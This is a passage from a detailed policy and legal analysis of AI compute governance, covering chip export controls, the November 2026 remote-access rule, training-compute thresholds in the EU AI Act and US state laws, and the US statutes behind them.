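Another remedy is to add up the chips' computing power. The November 2026 rule on remote access applies when a data centre gives companies based in arms-embargoed countries more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 758 H100s or 5,068 H20s, so a customer can't avoid the limit by renting many slow chips instead of a few fast ones. The total covers linked data centres as well as single sites. The law firm expects operators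 to ask whether they should keep these customers' computers separate from everyone else's, which suggests that how officials calculate the total will matter as much as the limit.

### Thresholds on training compute

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first large attempt in the United States to attach duties to training compute. It relied on a defence-production statute to require developers to report to the government if they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, because a comparatively small model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

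California and New York then passed laws of their own, while the EU's AI Act came into operation in stages.

| Measure | Training threshold | Further conditions | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological models | None | Report training, security measures and safety tests to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Developers can contest the classification; the European Commission can add smaller models | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model | Duties from August 2025; enforcement powers from August 2026 |
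| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Fullest duties only for developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models; report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million | Publish safety plans; report incidents within 72 hours | Signed December 2025; start date January 2027 |

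These thresholds determine which developers must test, report or publish, but none of them forbids training a model. In Europe, a developer whose model crosses the 10^25 threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission, and can argue to it that the model should be an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance because it has many users or unusual abilities.

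The two states use revenue as a second filter, so that a university or a start-up does not face the same duties as OpenAI. New York's original bill, which the legislature passed in June 2025, also covered models made by distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs, if the compute for them cost more than $5 million. This would have covered developers who obtained strong abilities without a large training run. The legislature and the governor later agreed on changes that brought the final law much closer to California's.

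The tenfold difference between the European and US state thresholds affects many models. Training a model with a trillion weights on 5 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model would fall under the European duties but not the state ones.

The federal government tried using a training-compute threshold again, this time in an export control. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included a category for the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The government never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule removed the category, as Morrison Foerster noted. As a result, federal export rules now limit chips, and the duties tied to training compute come from the states and the EU.

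### What each number can do

A chip limit applies to the seller before anyone has used the chip, when the seller may know little about the buyer's plans. An official can check whether a chip complies from its data sheet and a laboratory test. But the rule does not limit the size of the model a buyer can train. At 40 percent of their rated speed, about 29,000 H100s would complete 10^26 operations in 100 days, as would about 196,000 of the slower H20s. Using the H20s would take far more electricity and networking, which may be enough to keep a rival behind but would not make the training run impossible.

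A training threshold is based on the total computation a developer uses to train a model, regardless of how fast each chip is. A hospital with a single H100 owns a controlled chip but will never come near 10^25 FLOP. The threshold is also of little use at a border, because inspecting a chip doesn't show how much training it will be used for.

A limit on the speed of a whole cluster falls between the two. Biden's order required owners to report clusters able to perform 10^20 operations per second, about 100,000 H100s at 16 bits. The remote access limit of 12 million TPP, or 758 H100s, is about 130 times lower. A customer using exactly that much, again at 40 percent of rated speed, would need almost 13 months to reach 10^25 operations and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The cluster limit therefore restricts training a large model from scratch well before the state thresholds would. It restricts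 inference and small specialised models much less, because 758 H100s are ample for them.

The two kinds of rule also count operations differently. TPP gives an 8-bit operation half the weight of a 16-bit one, while the training thresholds count each as one operation. A developer who switches an H100 from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can therefore reach 10^26 operations in half the time, although the chip's TPP has not changed.

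It is harder to decide which computing to count toward a model's total. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, then adjust it on selected examples, and often finish with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. If the first stage takes 8 × 10^25 operations and reinforcement learning takes another 3 × 10^25, neither stage alone reaches 10^26, but together they total 1.1 × 10^26. California's law adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run, so this model would exceed its threshold. The EU's AI Act also uses a cumulative total, and its preamble mentions the generation of synthetic data, which is training material written by a model.

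Reinforcement learning makes the total harder to settle because much of the computing is inference. Producing a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes about six. If a model makes ten attempts at a problem and the developer trains it on only the best, the full total is 26 operations per weight for each token of that answer. Leaving out the nine discarded attempts reduces it to eight, so two people counting in good faith could differ by a factor of about three.

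A second company may also do the later stages of training. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest treating a company that modifies a model as its new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. In the example above, a second company that did the reinforcement learning would use 37.5 percent of the original compute and take on a provider's duties, but it would not take them on if it used only 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or 31 percent.

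Developers can estimate the total number of operations from the size of the model and the amount of data, or from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. The second method also requires an estimate of what share of their rated speed the chips achieved. Thirty thousand H100s running for 90 days at 40 percent of their rated speed perform 9.2 × 10^25 operations, just under the American thresholds. At 45 percent they perform 1.04 × 10^26, just over them. An error of that size matters little when the consequence is a published safety report, but under the training bans in some treaty proposals, it would determine whether the developer had broken the law.

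## Who may buy or rent controlled chips

A chip's score determines whether the rules cover it, but officials still have to decide who may buy or rent it. That decision is simple when a company in Shenzhen orders H100s for use there, but harder when one company owns the chips, another uses them, and both companies are outside China.

Suppose a Singapore company with no Chinese owners runs a data centre with 4,000 H100s. It rents 1,000 of them to another Singapore company, whose parent is in Shenzhen. The parent's engineers log in from China and train a model without any chip entering the country. Such arrangements were legal until November 2026. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reported that data centres in Southeast Asia had been free to supply computing power to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

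### Four kinds of control

A destination control restricts chips according to the country they are going to, so customs officers can apply it from the shipping documents. Before November 2026, Washington enforced no destination control on H100s bound for Singapore, so the owner of a data centre there could fill it with them without asking permission. Adding Singapore to the list of controlled countries would cover that data centre, but also every hospital and university in Singapore that wanted the same chips.

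A control by named buyer applies to companies on a published list, such as BIS's Entity List. A listing normally covers only the company it names, so if the Shenzhen parent were listed, its Singapore subsidiary could still buy chips. In September 2025 BIS extended listings to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the extension that November. BIS still told exporters to look for signs that an unlisted subsidiary would pass goods to its parent, according to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025). Neither version would cover the rental in the example, because the owner buys the chips and the tenant only rents them.

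A headquarters control depends on where the buyer, or the company at the top of its ownership chain, has its head office. The United States has had one for AI chips since 17 November 2023, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains. It applies when either head office is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, which the regulations call Country Group D:5. More than 20 countries are in this group, including China, Iran and North Korea, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). A seller therefore needs a licence to supply the tenant in Singapore, as it would to supply the parent in China, but not to supply the owner.

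An end-use control depends on what someone will do with the chip, wherever it goes. It is the only one of the four controls that can single out the rental, because the planned use includes giving a Shenzhen company access. It is also the hardest to apply. Use begins after the sale and can change at any time, so the control has to depend on what the seller knows. US export rules count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a seller can't escape the control by deliberately not asking.

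### From refusal to advance approval

Applicants who need a licence may still be able to get one. Officials usually publish how they will treat each class of application, and that policy can matter more than the requirement itself.

| Licensing stance | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption of denial | Officials refuse unless the applicant makes an unusually strong case | H200s for a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore |
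| Case-by-case review | Officials weigh each application without a preset answer | H200s shipped from the United States to China since January 2026 |
| Presumption of approval | Officials approve unless they find a reason not to | Orders within a country's quota under the AI Diffusion Rule |
| Licence exception | The seller ships without a licence if it meets set conditions | Fast gaming cards, after notice to BIS |
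| Pre-approved data centre | Officials vet a site once, and sellers can then supply it without separate licences | The programme BIS opened in October 2024 |

If the Singapore owner needed a licence and faced a presumption of denial, it would probably have to drop its tenant before applying. Under case-by-case review, the owner could negotiate, for instance by offering to cap the tenant's share of the chips or to hand over usage records. A licence exception is quicker for everyone, but it leaves the first judgement to a seller who wants the sale to go ahead.

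Advance approval suits large operators that order chips every few months. BIS promised in *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) to review each candidate against "detailed and verifiable criteria". But officials approve a site, while the risk lies in its customers. Approval in January is poor evidence about a customer who arrives in June, unless the owner has to report new customers and someone reads the reports.

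### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week in office, the Biden administration combined most of these tools in one worldwide system. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy almost freely. Arms-embargoed countries could expect refusal. Every other country got a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Officials would presume approval up to the quota and denial beyond it.

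Fifty thousand H100s is about a twelfth of Epoch AI's estimate of SpaceXAI's fleet at the end of 2025, so the quota was tight for a whole country. Buyers could avoid the quota in two ways. They could order up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and without counting against their country's quota. Large operators could also apply for advance approval. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* describes two versions of this approval. American and some allied companies could get a single "universal" authorisation to build in any country not under an arms embargo, while companies from elsewhere could get a "national" one for specified locations.

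Singapore was in the middle tier, so the quota would have limited what the Shenzhen company could rent there by limiting the chips available to everybody in Singapore. This is a blunt way to restrict one tenant. Its advantage over narrower rules is that a smuggler gains less by moving the business across a border when nearly every country is under some limit.

The chip industry objected strongly. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, complained that the government had written the rule without formally consulting companies, called it "poorly calibrated" and disputed the claim that it would leave most AI technology alone (SIA, 2025). The group was not neutral, since its members sell the chips. Partner governments also protested, understandably, since the rule put India, Poland and Switzerland in the middle tier. The Trump administration said the rule would stifle innovation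 and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

BIS did not formally remove the Diffusion Rule for another 18 months, and the delay caused an unexpected problem. The rule had moved the headquarters control for the fastest chips from its own section into the new worldwide licence requirement. Once BIS stopped enforcing that requirement, exporters could wonder whether the headquarters control still applied. If it did not, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia might be able to buy Nvidia's newest chips without a licence. Quartz (2026) reported on the question of whether Chinese AI companies had done this.

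BIS answered on 31 May 2026, more than a year after the announcement, that the 2023 control had applied all along. It also said that, until further notice, genuine data-centre operators could keep using chips they already had. A government that wants to abandon part of a regime therefore needs to repeal that part properly and check which older provisions it contains.

### Reversals over the H20 and the H200

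While the worldwide rule went unenforced, the US government repeatedly changed its policy on sales to China itself. The H20, which Nvidia had designed to fall just under the 2023 limits, needed no export licence until April 2025, when the government told Nvidia that one was required. In July Nvidia said officials had assured it that they would grant licences. They began granting them in August, after Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

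The H20 went from free sale to an effective ban and then to licensed sale in about four months, although neither its specifications nor the published limits changed. The US government imposed the licence requirement by letter, then relaxed it by becoming more willing to approve applications. Governments can act quickly this way, but a Chinese developer or a Singapore landlord making a five-year plan for a data centre cannot tell what the policy will be when the chips are ready.

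In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government. The H200's TPP is nearly seven times that of the H20, which officials had blocked eight months earlier. A January 2026 rule then replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below set limits on TPP and memory bandwidth, including the H200.

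Before officials will consider an application on these terms, the exporter must certify that American customers have enough supply, in addition to meeting the laboratory testing requirement described earlier. The buyer must also have know-your-customer checks and safeguards on remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). These are meant to stop a Chinese data centre with a licence from renting its H200s to a company that could not get one.

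The rule also caps sales of each product to China at half the TPP sold to American customers. If Americans had bought a million H200s, Chinese companies could buy 500,000. By Epoch AI's estimates, those 500,000 chips would equal about half of all the AI compute that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. The cap protects American buyers from shortages but does little to keep China's stock small. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* similarly argues that the policy gives China more high-end chips than it would otherwise have and is hard to enforce.

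The new terms apply only to chips shipped from the United States to China or Macau. In the January rule, BIS (2026) kept the presumption of denial for H200s sent to China from a third country and for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

In March 2026 news organisations reported a draft rule that set tiers by purchase size, with heavier conditions on larger orders. The Commerce Department withdrew it. The approach has some appeal, because a few hundred chips cannot train a frontier model while 100,000 can, and because it would not have ranked some countries below others. But a buyer can split one large order among several companies, so officials would have had to add up purchases by ultimate owner. A rule based only on size would also have treated the owner in the Singapore example the same whether it rented its 4,000 chips to a local bank or to the Shenzhen subsidiary.

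### The remote access rule

By this time the rental market was the obvious gap in the controls. The Institute for Security and Technology called cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that could not import chips. BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that its export rules did not cover supplying computing capacity over a network, according to a client alert by the law firm Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

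The replacement came out on 16 November 2026 and took effect three days later. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds an end-use control, section 744.24 of the export regulations. It works by controlling the movement of chips to data centres that rent to certain customers. A licence is necessary when all of the following are true:

1. Someone exports controlled AI chips or computers containing them, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country.
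2. The chips will go into a data centre that gives computing power, directly or indirectly, to companies with a headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country.
3. The computing power available to those companies exceeds 12 million TPP.
4. The person sending or transferring the chips knows this.

Officials review applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user, because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. A data-centre owner that relies on this exemption has to know what its tenant is running, since the same chips can rank videos or train a language model.

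The word "indirectly" covers rental through a middleman. If the Singapore owner rents to a cloud reseller and the reseller rents to the Shenzhen subsidiary, the owner must still identify the final customer. Garekar reported that every data centre in Singapore will therefore have to check its clients' ownership.

Morrison Foerster explains further provisions that make the control harder to avoid. The 12 million TPP can be in one building or spread across data centres that share work and data over a network as a single system. The control also covers a later change of use. If the owner bought its H100s for a local bank and then gave them to the Shenzhen subsidiary, it would need a licence at that point, even if it had bought them second-hand. US rules normally exempt a foreign product that contains only a small share of American parts, but section 744.24 does not, so building the chips into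 a foreign-made server would not avoid the control.

### What 12 million TPP can do

At 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilisation, the 758 H100s that make up 12 million TPP would perform 3 × 10^17 operations per second. A customer could therefore complete roughly 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds).

This is well below the European and state training thresholds, but still a useful amount. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million H800 hours. The H800 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, so 758 H100s could repeat the run in about five months. A tenant just under the limit could therefore train a model that would have been among the best open models two years ago, but could not keep up with developers that have hundreds of thousands of chips.

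The limit applies to a single data centre or a linked group, so a customer can get round it by spreading rentals across unconnected sites. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected data centres, run by different owners, without taking any of them over 12 million TPP. It could not combine all 7,000 in a single training run, because that would link the sites. But it could run ten sets of experiments, or serve a finished model to the public, since neither needs fast connections between sites. To close this gap, someone would have to add up each customer's rentals across all its suppliers, because no single supplier can see the total.

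Data centres inside the United States are also outside the rule, which BIS wrote for chips overseas.

### Existing tenants and the five added countries

For the Singapore data centre, the answer now depends on when the chips arrived and who owns the building. The tenant's 1,000 H100s amount to 15.8 million TPP, which is over the limit. Because the owner was already supplying them when the rule came out, it has until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to get a licence if it wants to continue. Otherwise it will "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for an owner that plans to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but much weaker for one that plans to run its current chips until they wear out.

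The owner could instead cut the tenant to 750 H100s, which come to 11.9 million TPP, and need no licence under section 744.24.

It would still need one for any new chips, because the rule also adds a destination control for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS says these countries have an unusually high risk of diversion, the movement of chips to buyers or places the rules forbid. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

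Buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt from the five-country requirement if suppliers report the transactions. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Amazon could therefore add H100s to a data centre in Singapore without the destination licence that a local competitor would need, but it would still need a licence under section 744.24 to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

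The rule also tightens checks on companies that design chips for a foundry to make. Foundries and packaging plants must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre product unless they can show otherwise. Designers from countries that face a licence requirement now have fewer ways to overcome that presumption. Without this change, a Chinese company that could not buy or rent enough Nvidia chips might have set up a design office in Singapore and ordered chips of its own design.

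Taken with the January rule, these provisions give one Shenzhen company very different prospects depending on how it tries to use H200s.

| Route | Treatment of the application |
|---|---|
| Buy H200s shipped from the United States to Shenzhen | Case-by-case review, if the January conditions are met |
| Buy H200s from a third country for use in Shenzhen | Presumption of denial |
| Have its Singapore subsidiary buy H200s | Presumption of denial |
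| Rent more than 12 million TPP of H200s in Singapore | Case-by-case review for the data centre |
| Rent less than that in Singapore | No end-use licence, though new chips need a destination licence unless the owner is American |

Favouring shipments from the United States makes some sense, because a laboratory there can test the chips and officials can collect the government's share. But the treatment of the subsidiary is hard to defend on security grounds. Singapore cooperates with American investigators, at least to some extent, and its authorities could seize H200s held there, whereas American officials cannot recover them from Shenzhen. Renting is even easier to reverse, because the owner can cut off a tenant within minutes.

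### Early reactions

The rule is narrower than the one it replaced. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* described it in August, while it was still a draft, as a "cut-down AI diffusion rule". It drops the quotas and worldwide tiers and concentrates on Chinese customers and five countries. But a determined buyer can move to a sixth country, and the Commerce Secretary then has to notice the move and add that country to the list.

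Within hours, Singapore's ministries said they were studying the measure, talking to affected companies and exploring with Washington how Singapore companies could keep "trusted access". They have reason to cooperate because BIS warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under the export rules. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the next day, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

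According to BIS (2026), officials at the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The authorship matters because BIS staff will have to tell operators what counts as a linked data centre or a recommender system, terms that other officials chose.

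The law firm Morrison Foerster called some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", and advised companies to comment on the threshold and on how officials add up linked sites. The government issued the rule without asking for comments first. Comments are now due by 19 January 2027, which leaves BIS 29 days to change the rule before existing data centres need licences.

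## Legal authority in the United States and allied countries

BIS can regulate chips only because Congress gave the president power over exports, and any rule that goes beyond that power is open to challenge in court. A compute regime needs legal authority for at least six tasks. American law provides ample authority for some of them and none for one.

| Task | Main US law | Where the law stops |
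|---|---|---|
| Control chip exports | Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) | Something must leave the country or change hands or use abroad |
| Reach foreign-made chips | ECRA, through the foreign direct product rule | The chip needs a link to American technology, and foreign companies must comply |
| Control remote access | ECRA, through the movement of the chips | Chips inside the United States |
| Make cloud companies identify customers | International Emergency Economic Powers Act; ECRA licence conditions | Domestic customers; sellers without a licence |
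| Make developers report training | Defense Production Act | Information only, under a temporary statute |
| Halt a training run | None | |

### Exports

President Trump signed ECRA on 13 August 2018 as part of that year's defence bill (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). ECRA has no expiry date. Congress had let the previous statute lapse, so for most of the period from 1994 until ECRA was signed, presidents kept export controls in force by declaring emergencies.

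The act requires the president to control the export, re-export and in-country transfer of commodities, software and technology "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", whoever is moving them. The controls are for national security and foreign policy, both broad enough grounds to cover AI chips. Congress exempted most decisions under the act from the usual duty to consult the public and the usual route to judicial review, so BIS could put the remote access rule into force before inviting comments. A company can still argue that BIS has exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, but it can't ask a judge to decide whether a limit of 4,800 TPP was sensible.

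Section 1758 of the act lets officials add emerging and foundational technologies to the control lists, a power that a regime will need as methods change. It is less useful against ideas already in circulation, because the export regulations exclude most published information. BIS sent a rule under this section to the White House budget office in June 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (2026).

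ECRA also covers what Americans do abroad, even when no item moves, but only for a short list of subjects: nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and foreign military, security and intelligence services. BIS has read this list broadly. In October 2022 it required Americans to get a licence before supporting advanced chip factories in China, reasoning that the chips could end up in weapons programmes. The same reasoning could cover an American engineer who helps a Chinese company train a model with military uses, but it would be hard to extend to one who helps train a model that recommends videos.

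### Chips made abroad

TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so a chip can go from the factory to a buyer in Malaysia without entering the United States. The US government still claims authority over it through the foreign direct product rule, a regulation under ECRA that treats some foreign-made goods as if they were American.

The rule has two tests. Under the first, the product must come directly from listed American software or technology, or from a factory whose essential equipment does. The second depends on what the product is and, in some versions of the rule, where it is going or who is buying it. An AI chip designed with American software and etched by machines from Applied Materials meets the first test on both grounds, and almost no advanced factory operates without American tools.

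BIS used the rule against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020 and wrote a version for advanced computing chips in 2022. The AI Diffusion Rule then extended that version to chips going anywhere in the world. The November 2026 rule removed most of the Diffusion Rule but kept this extension, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) points out. Although not every sale needs a licence, the worldwide scope lets BIS impose a licence requirement on any country, as it did for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries, without first having to establish that it has jurisdiction over the chips.

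ECRA never defines which items are subject to American jurisdiction, so the rule rests on long practice and on the cooperation of foreign companies, which they have not always given willingly. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments called the order unlawful, and a court in The Hague told Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, to deliver the goods it had promised. The administration withdrew the order within months.

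TSMC is much more exposed than the pipeline suppliers were, because it needs American machines, parts and software every week. This dependence encourages compliance more than any legal argument does, but it would weaken if foreign factories found other suppliers.

### Whether renting is an export

In 2009 and 2014, BIS advised that its rules did not cover renting out computing capacity. This advice fits the wording of ECRA, which defines an export as the shipment or transmission of an item out of the country. If a company in Shenzhen rents an H100 in Virginia, the chip stays in Virginia, and the customer receives results rather than a commodity. BIS has treated hosted software in much the same way, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Foreigners may use a program on an American server without this counting as an export, as long as they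 can't download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology.

There is a decent argument for treating chip rental as an export. The chip controls are meant to limit what a Chinese developer can train, and an hour on a rented chip is as useful for training as an hour on one the developer owns. The results sent to the customer may also include a finished model's weights, which look a lot like software or technology. Even if renting the chip was not an export, the Diffusion Rule's now-deleted licence requirement for weights could have applied to sending the customer a large enough model.

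On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026). The bill would amend ECRA to cover foreigners' remote use of advanced computing, including through cloud services, when that use poses a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The firm thinks the bill would enhance powers that are "already broad". A data-centre owner in court would argue that BIS lacks this power now, because Congress would not bother to grant BIS a power it already had. Until the Senate acts, whether BIS already has the power will remain open to dispute.

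The November rule mostly avoids the question. BIS calls it "a logical extension of existing controls", and in form it is, because the licence requirement applies to moving the chips, not to renting them out. An exporter who ships H100s to Singapore, knowing that the data centre will serve a Shenzhen company above the limit, is exporting a commodity in the ordinary sense.

It is harder to cover a data centre that buys its chips to serve a local bank and takes on the Shenzhen company a year later. BIS can rely on the statute's definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. It can reasonably argue that the chips' use has changed even though they have not moved, but an owner could reply that the use is still renting out computing power and only the customer is new.

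BIS's legal authority is weakest over data centres that already had Chinese tenants when the rule came out, because they have shipped nothing since and the use of their chips has not changed. BIS threatened those that fail to get a licence only with restrictions on future exports, whereas breaking an existing licence requirement normally brings fines or prosecution. BIS may have chosen this sanction because it doubted that it could punish them for continuing to serve those tenants.

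None of this applies to chips in the United States. Selling one to an American cloud company is not an export, and ECRA covers in-country transfers only within foreign countries. A Chinese company can therefore rent chips in the United States that the rule keeps it from renting in Singapore, unless another restriction applies to that company. The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap because it depends on who is using the computer, wherever the computer is.

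### Identifying cloud customers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president regulate or block dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. In January 2021, Trump used it to order the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. Biden's 2023 executive order told Commerce to make them report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks as well. Commerce published a draft rule covering both requirements in January 2024 but did not finish it before Biden left office.

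The emergency act suits this task because the customers are foreign. It could not support a general register of everyone who rents a large cluster, most of whom are American. The act also exempts "information or informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption to block Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. A developer could argue that a model's weights are informational materials, and no court has given a clear answer.

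Export licences offer another route, because officials who can refuse a sale can also attach conditions to it. In its January 2026 policy on chips for China, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires the applicant to list the buyer's remote users that are based in, or owned by a parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. Officials can make such conditions as detailed as they like, but the conditions bind only companies that need a licence.

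A weaker proposal in Congress, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the bill in June 2026. It might help companies that worry about breaching a customer's confidence, but it does nothing about companies that would rather not know about misuse.

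### Reporting training runs

Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that helps the government get what it needs for national defence. Section 705 of the act lets the president demand information from companies to find out what American industry can do. The order used this power to require reports on ongoing and planned training runs above its threshold. In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would make the reports quarterly, with each one looking six months ahead, but the order was revoked before the rule was final.

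Officials had used section 705 for decades to survey suppliers of goods such as ship parts and semiconductors. Critics said a standing duty to report on privately funded software was closer to regulation than to a survey. The government answered that it could not judge what industry might contribute to defence without knowing what the most capable models could do. No court decided the question before Trump revoked the order.

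A later president could issue a similar order without new legislation if section 705 of the Defense Production Act is in force at the time. Like most of the Act, section 705 is temporary, and Congress has to renew it every few years, which makes it a poor basis for records meant to cover decades. The government can also use the section only to obtain reports. If a developer disclosed that it planned to train a model its own staff considered dangerous, officials could not use section 705 to forbid the training.

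### Halting a training run

Nothing else in federal law clearly gives them that power. A company that trains a model in Texas, on chips it owns, for its own use, exports nothing. Under ECRA, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export, so BIS could in principle make it hard for a laboratory to keep foreign researchers on a project, but the laboratory could finish the training run with American staff. The emergency powers act applies only if there is a foreign threat and a foreign interest in the property. Some AI companies have foreign shareholders, but that would be a weak legal basis for a training ban.

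Without a statute behind it, a presidential order to stop training an AI model would conflict with a 1952 Supreme Court precedent. Harry Truman had ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Court ruled against him because no statute allowed it. Companies might comply with such an order anyway, as they did when officials raised concerns about finished models in 2026, but regulators can't count on that from the developer they most need to stop.

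In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed legislation to fill the gap. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block training it considered too risky. Developers would also wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

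Sacks has a point about who would find the rules easiest to meet, since Anthropic already employs people to do such assessments. But the objection concerns how a blocking power should work, and existing law contains no such power.

Drug regulation offers a precedent for such a statute. A company that wants to test a new drug on people must send its plans to the Food and Drug Administration 30 days before it starts. The trial can then begin unless the agency puts it on hold, which it can do if it finds an unreasonable risk and gives its reasons. A similar statute for AI would have to say which training runs developers must announce, what evidence would justify a hold, how long a hold could last and how a developer could appeal. The evidence is the difficult part, because an official deciding on a training run has to predict the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet, whereas drug regulators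 can look at animal tests before a drug is given to people. Amodei's waiting period is easier to apply, because by then the stronger model exists and evaluators can test it.

### Taking a share of the revenue

The US government can refuse a chip export, but that power doesn't necessarily let it charge for permission. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it a 15 percent share of China revenue. ECRA is a plain obstacle to this arrangement because it provides that "No fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. The Constitution is another, because it bans any tax or duty on "Articles exported from any State".

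The licences came after the companies promised the money, so it is hard to accept the defence that the payment was voluntary and therefore neither a fee nor a tax. Calling it a fee for a service would not help either. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo and not on the exporter's use of the harbour. A share of chip revenue has the same defect. Reviewing a $10 million order may take officials about as much work as reviewing a $1 billion order to the same customer, but at 15 percent the smaller order would bring in $1.5 million and the larger $150 million.

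That August, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published any regulation to codify the payment. Officials found a more careful route for the 25 percent share of H200 sales. On 14 January 2026 the president imposed a 25 percent tariff on the same chips under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets presidents restrict imports that threaten national security. The chips come from Taiwan, and under the licensing policy each shipment must pass through an American laboratory before it can go to China, so the chips enter the United States and become subject to the tariff.

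This is formally a tax on imports, which the Constitution allows. It also avoids the emergency powers act, which the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 does not authorise tariffs. But it still looks like a tax on exports in substance. Morrison Foerster describes a charge on chips bound for certain users abroad, with exemptions for imports that support America's own technology supply chain. The president found that importing these chips threatens national security, yet the tax applies to chips that leave the country and exempts many that stay. A court that considered the substance of the tax rather than its form might well object.

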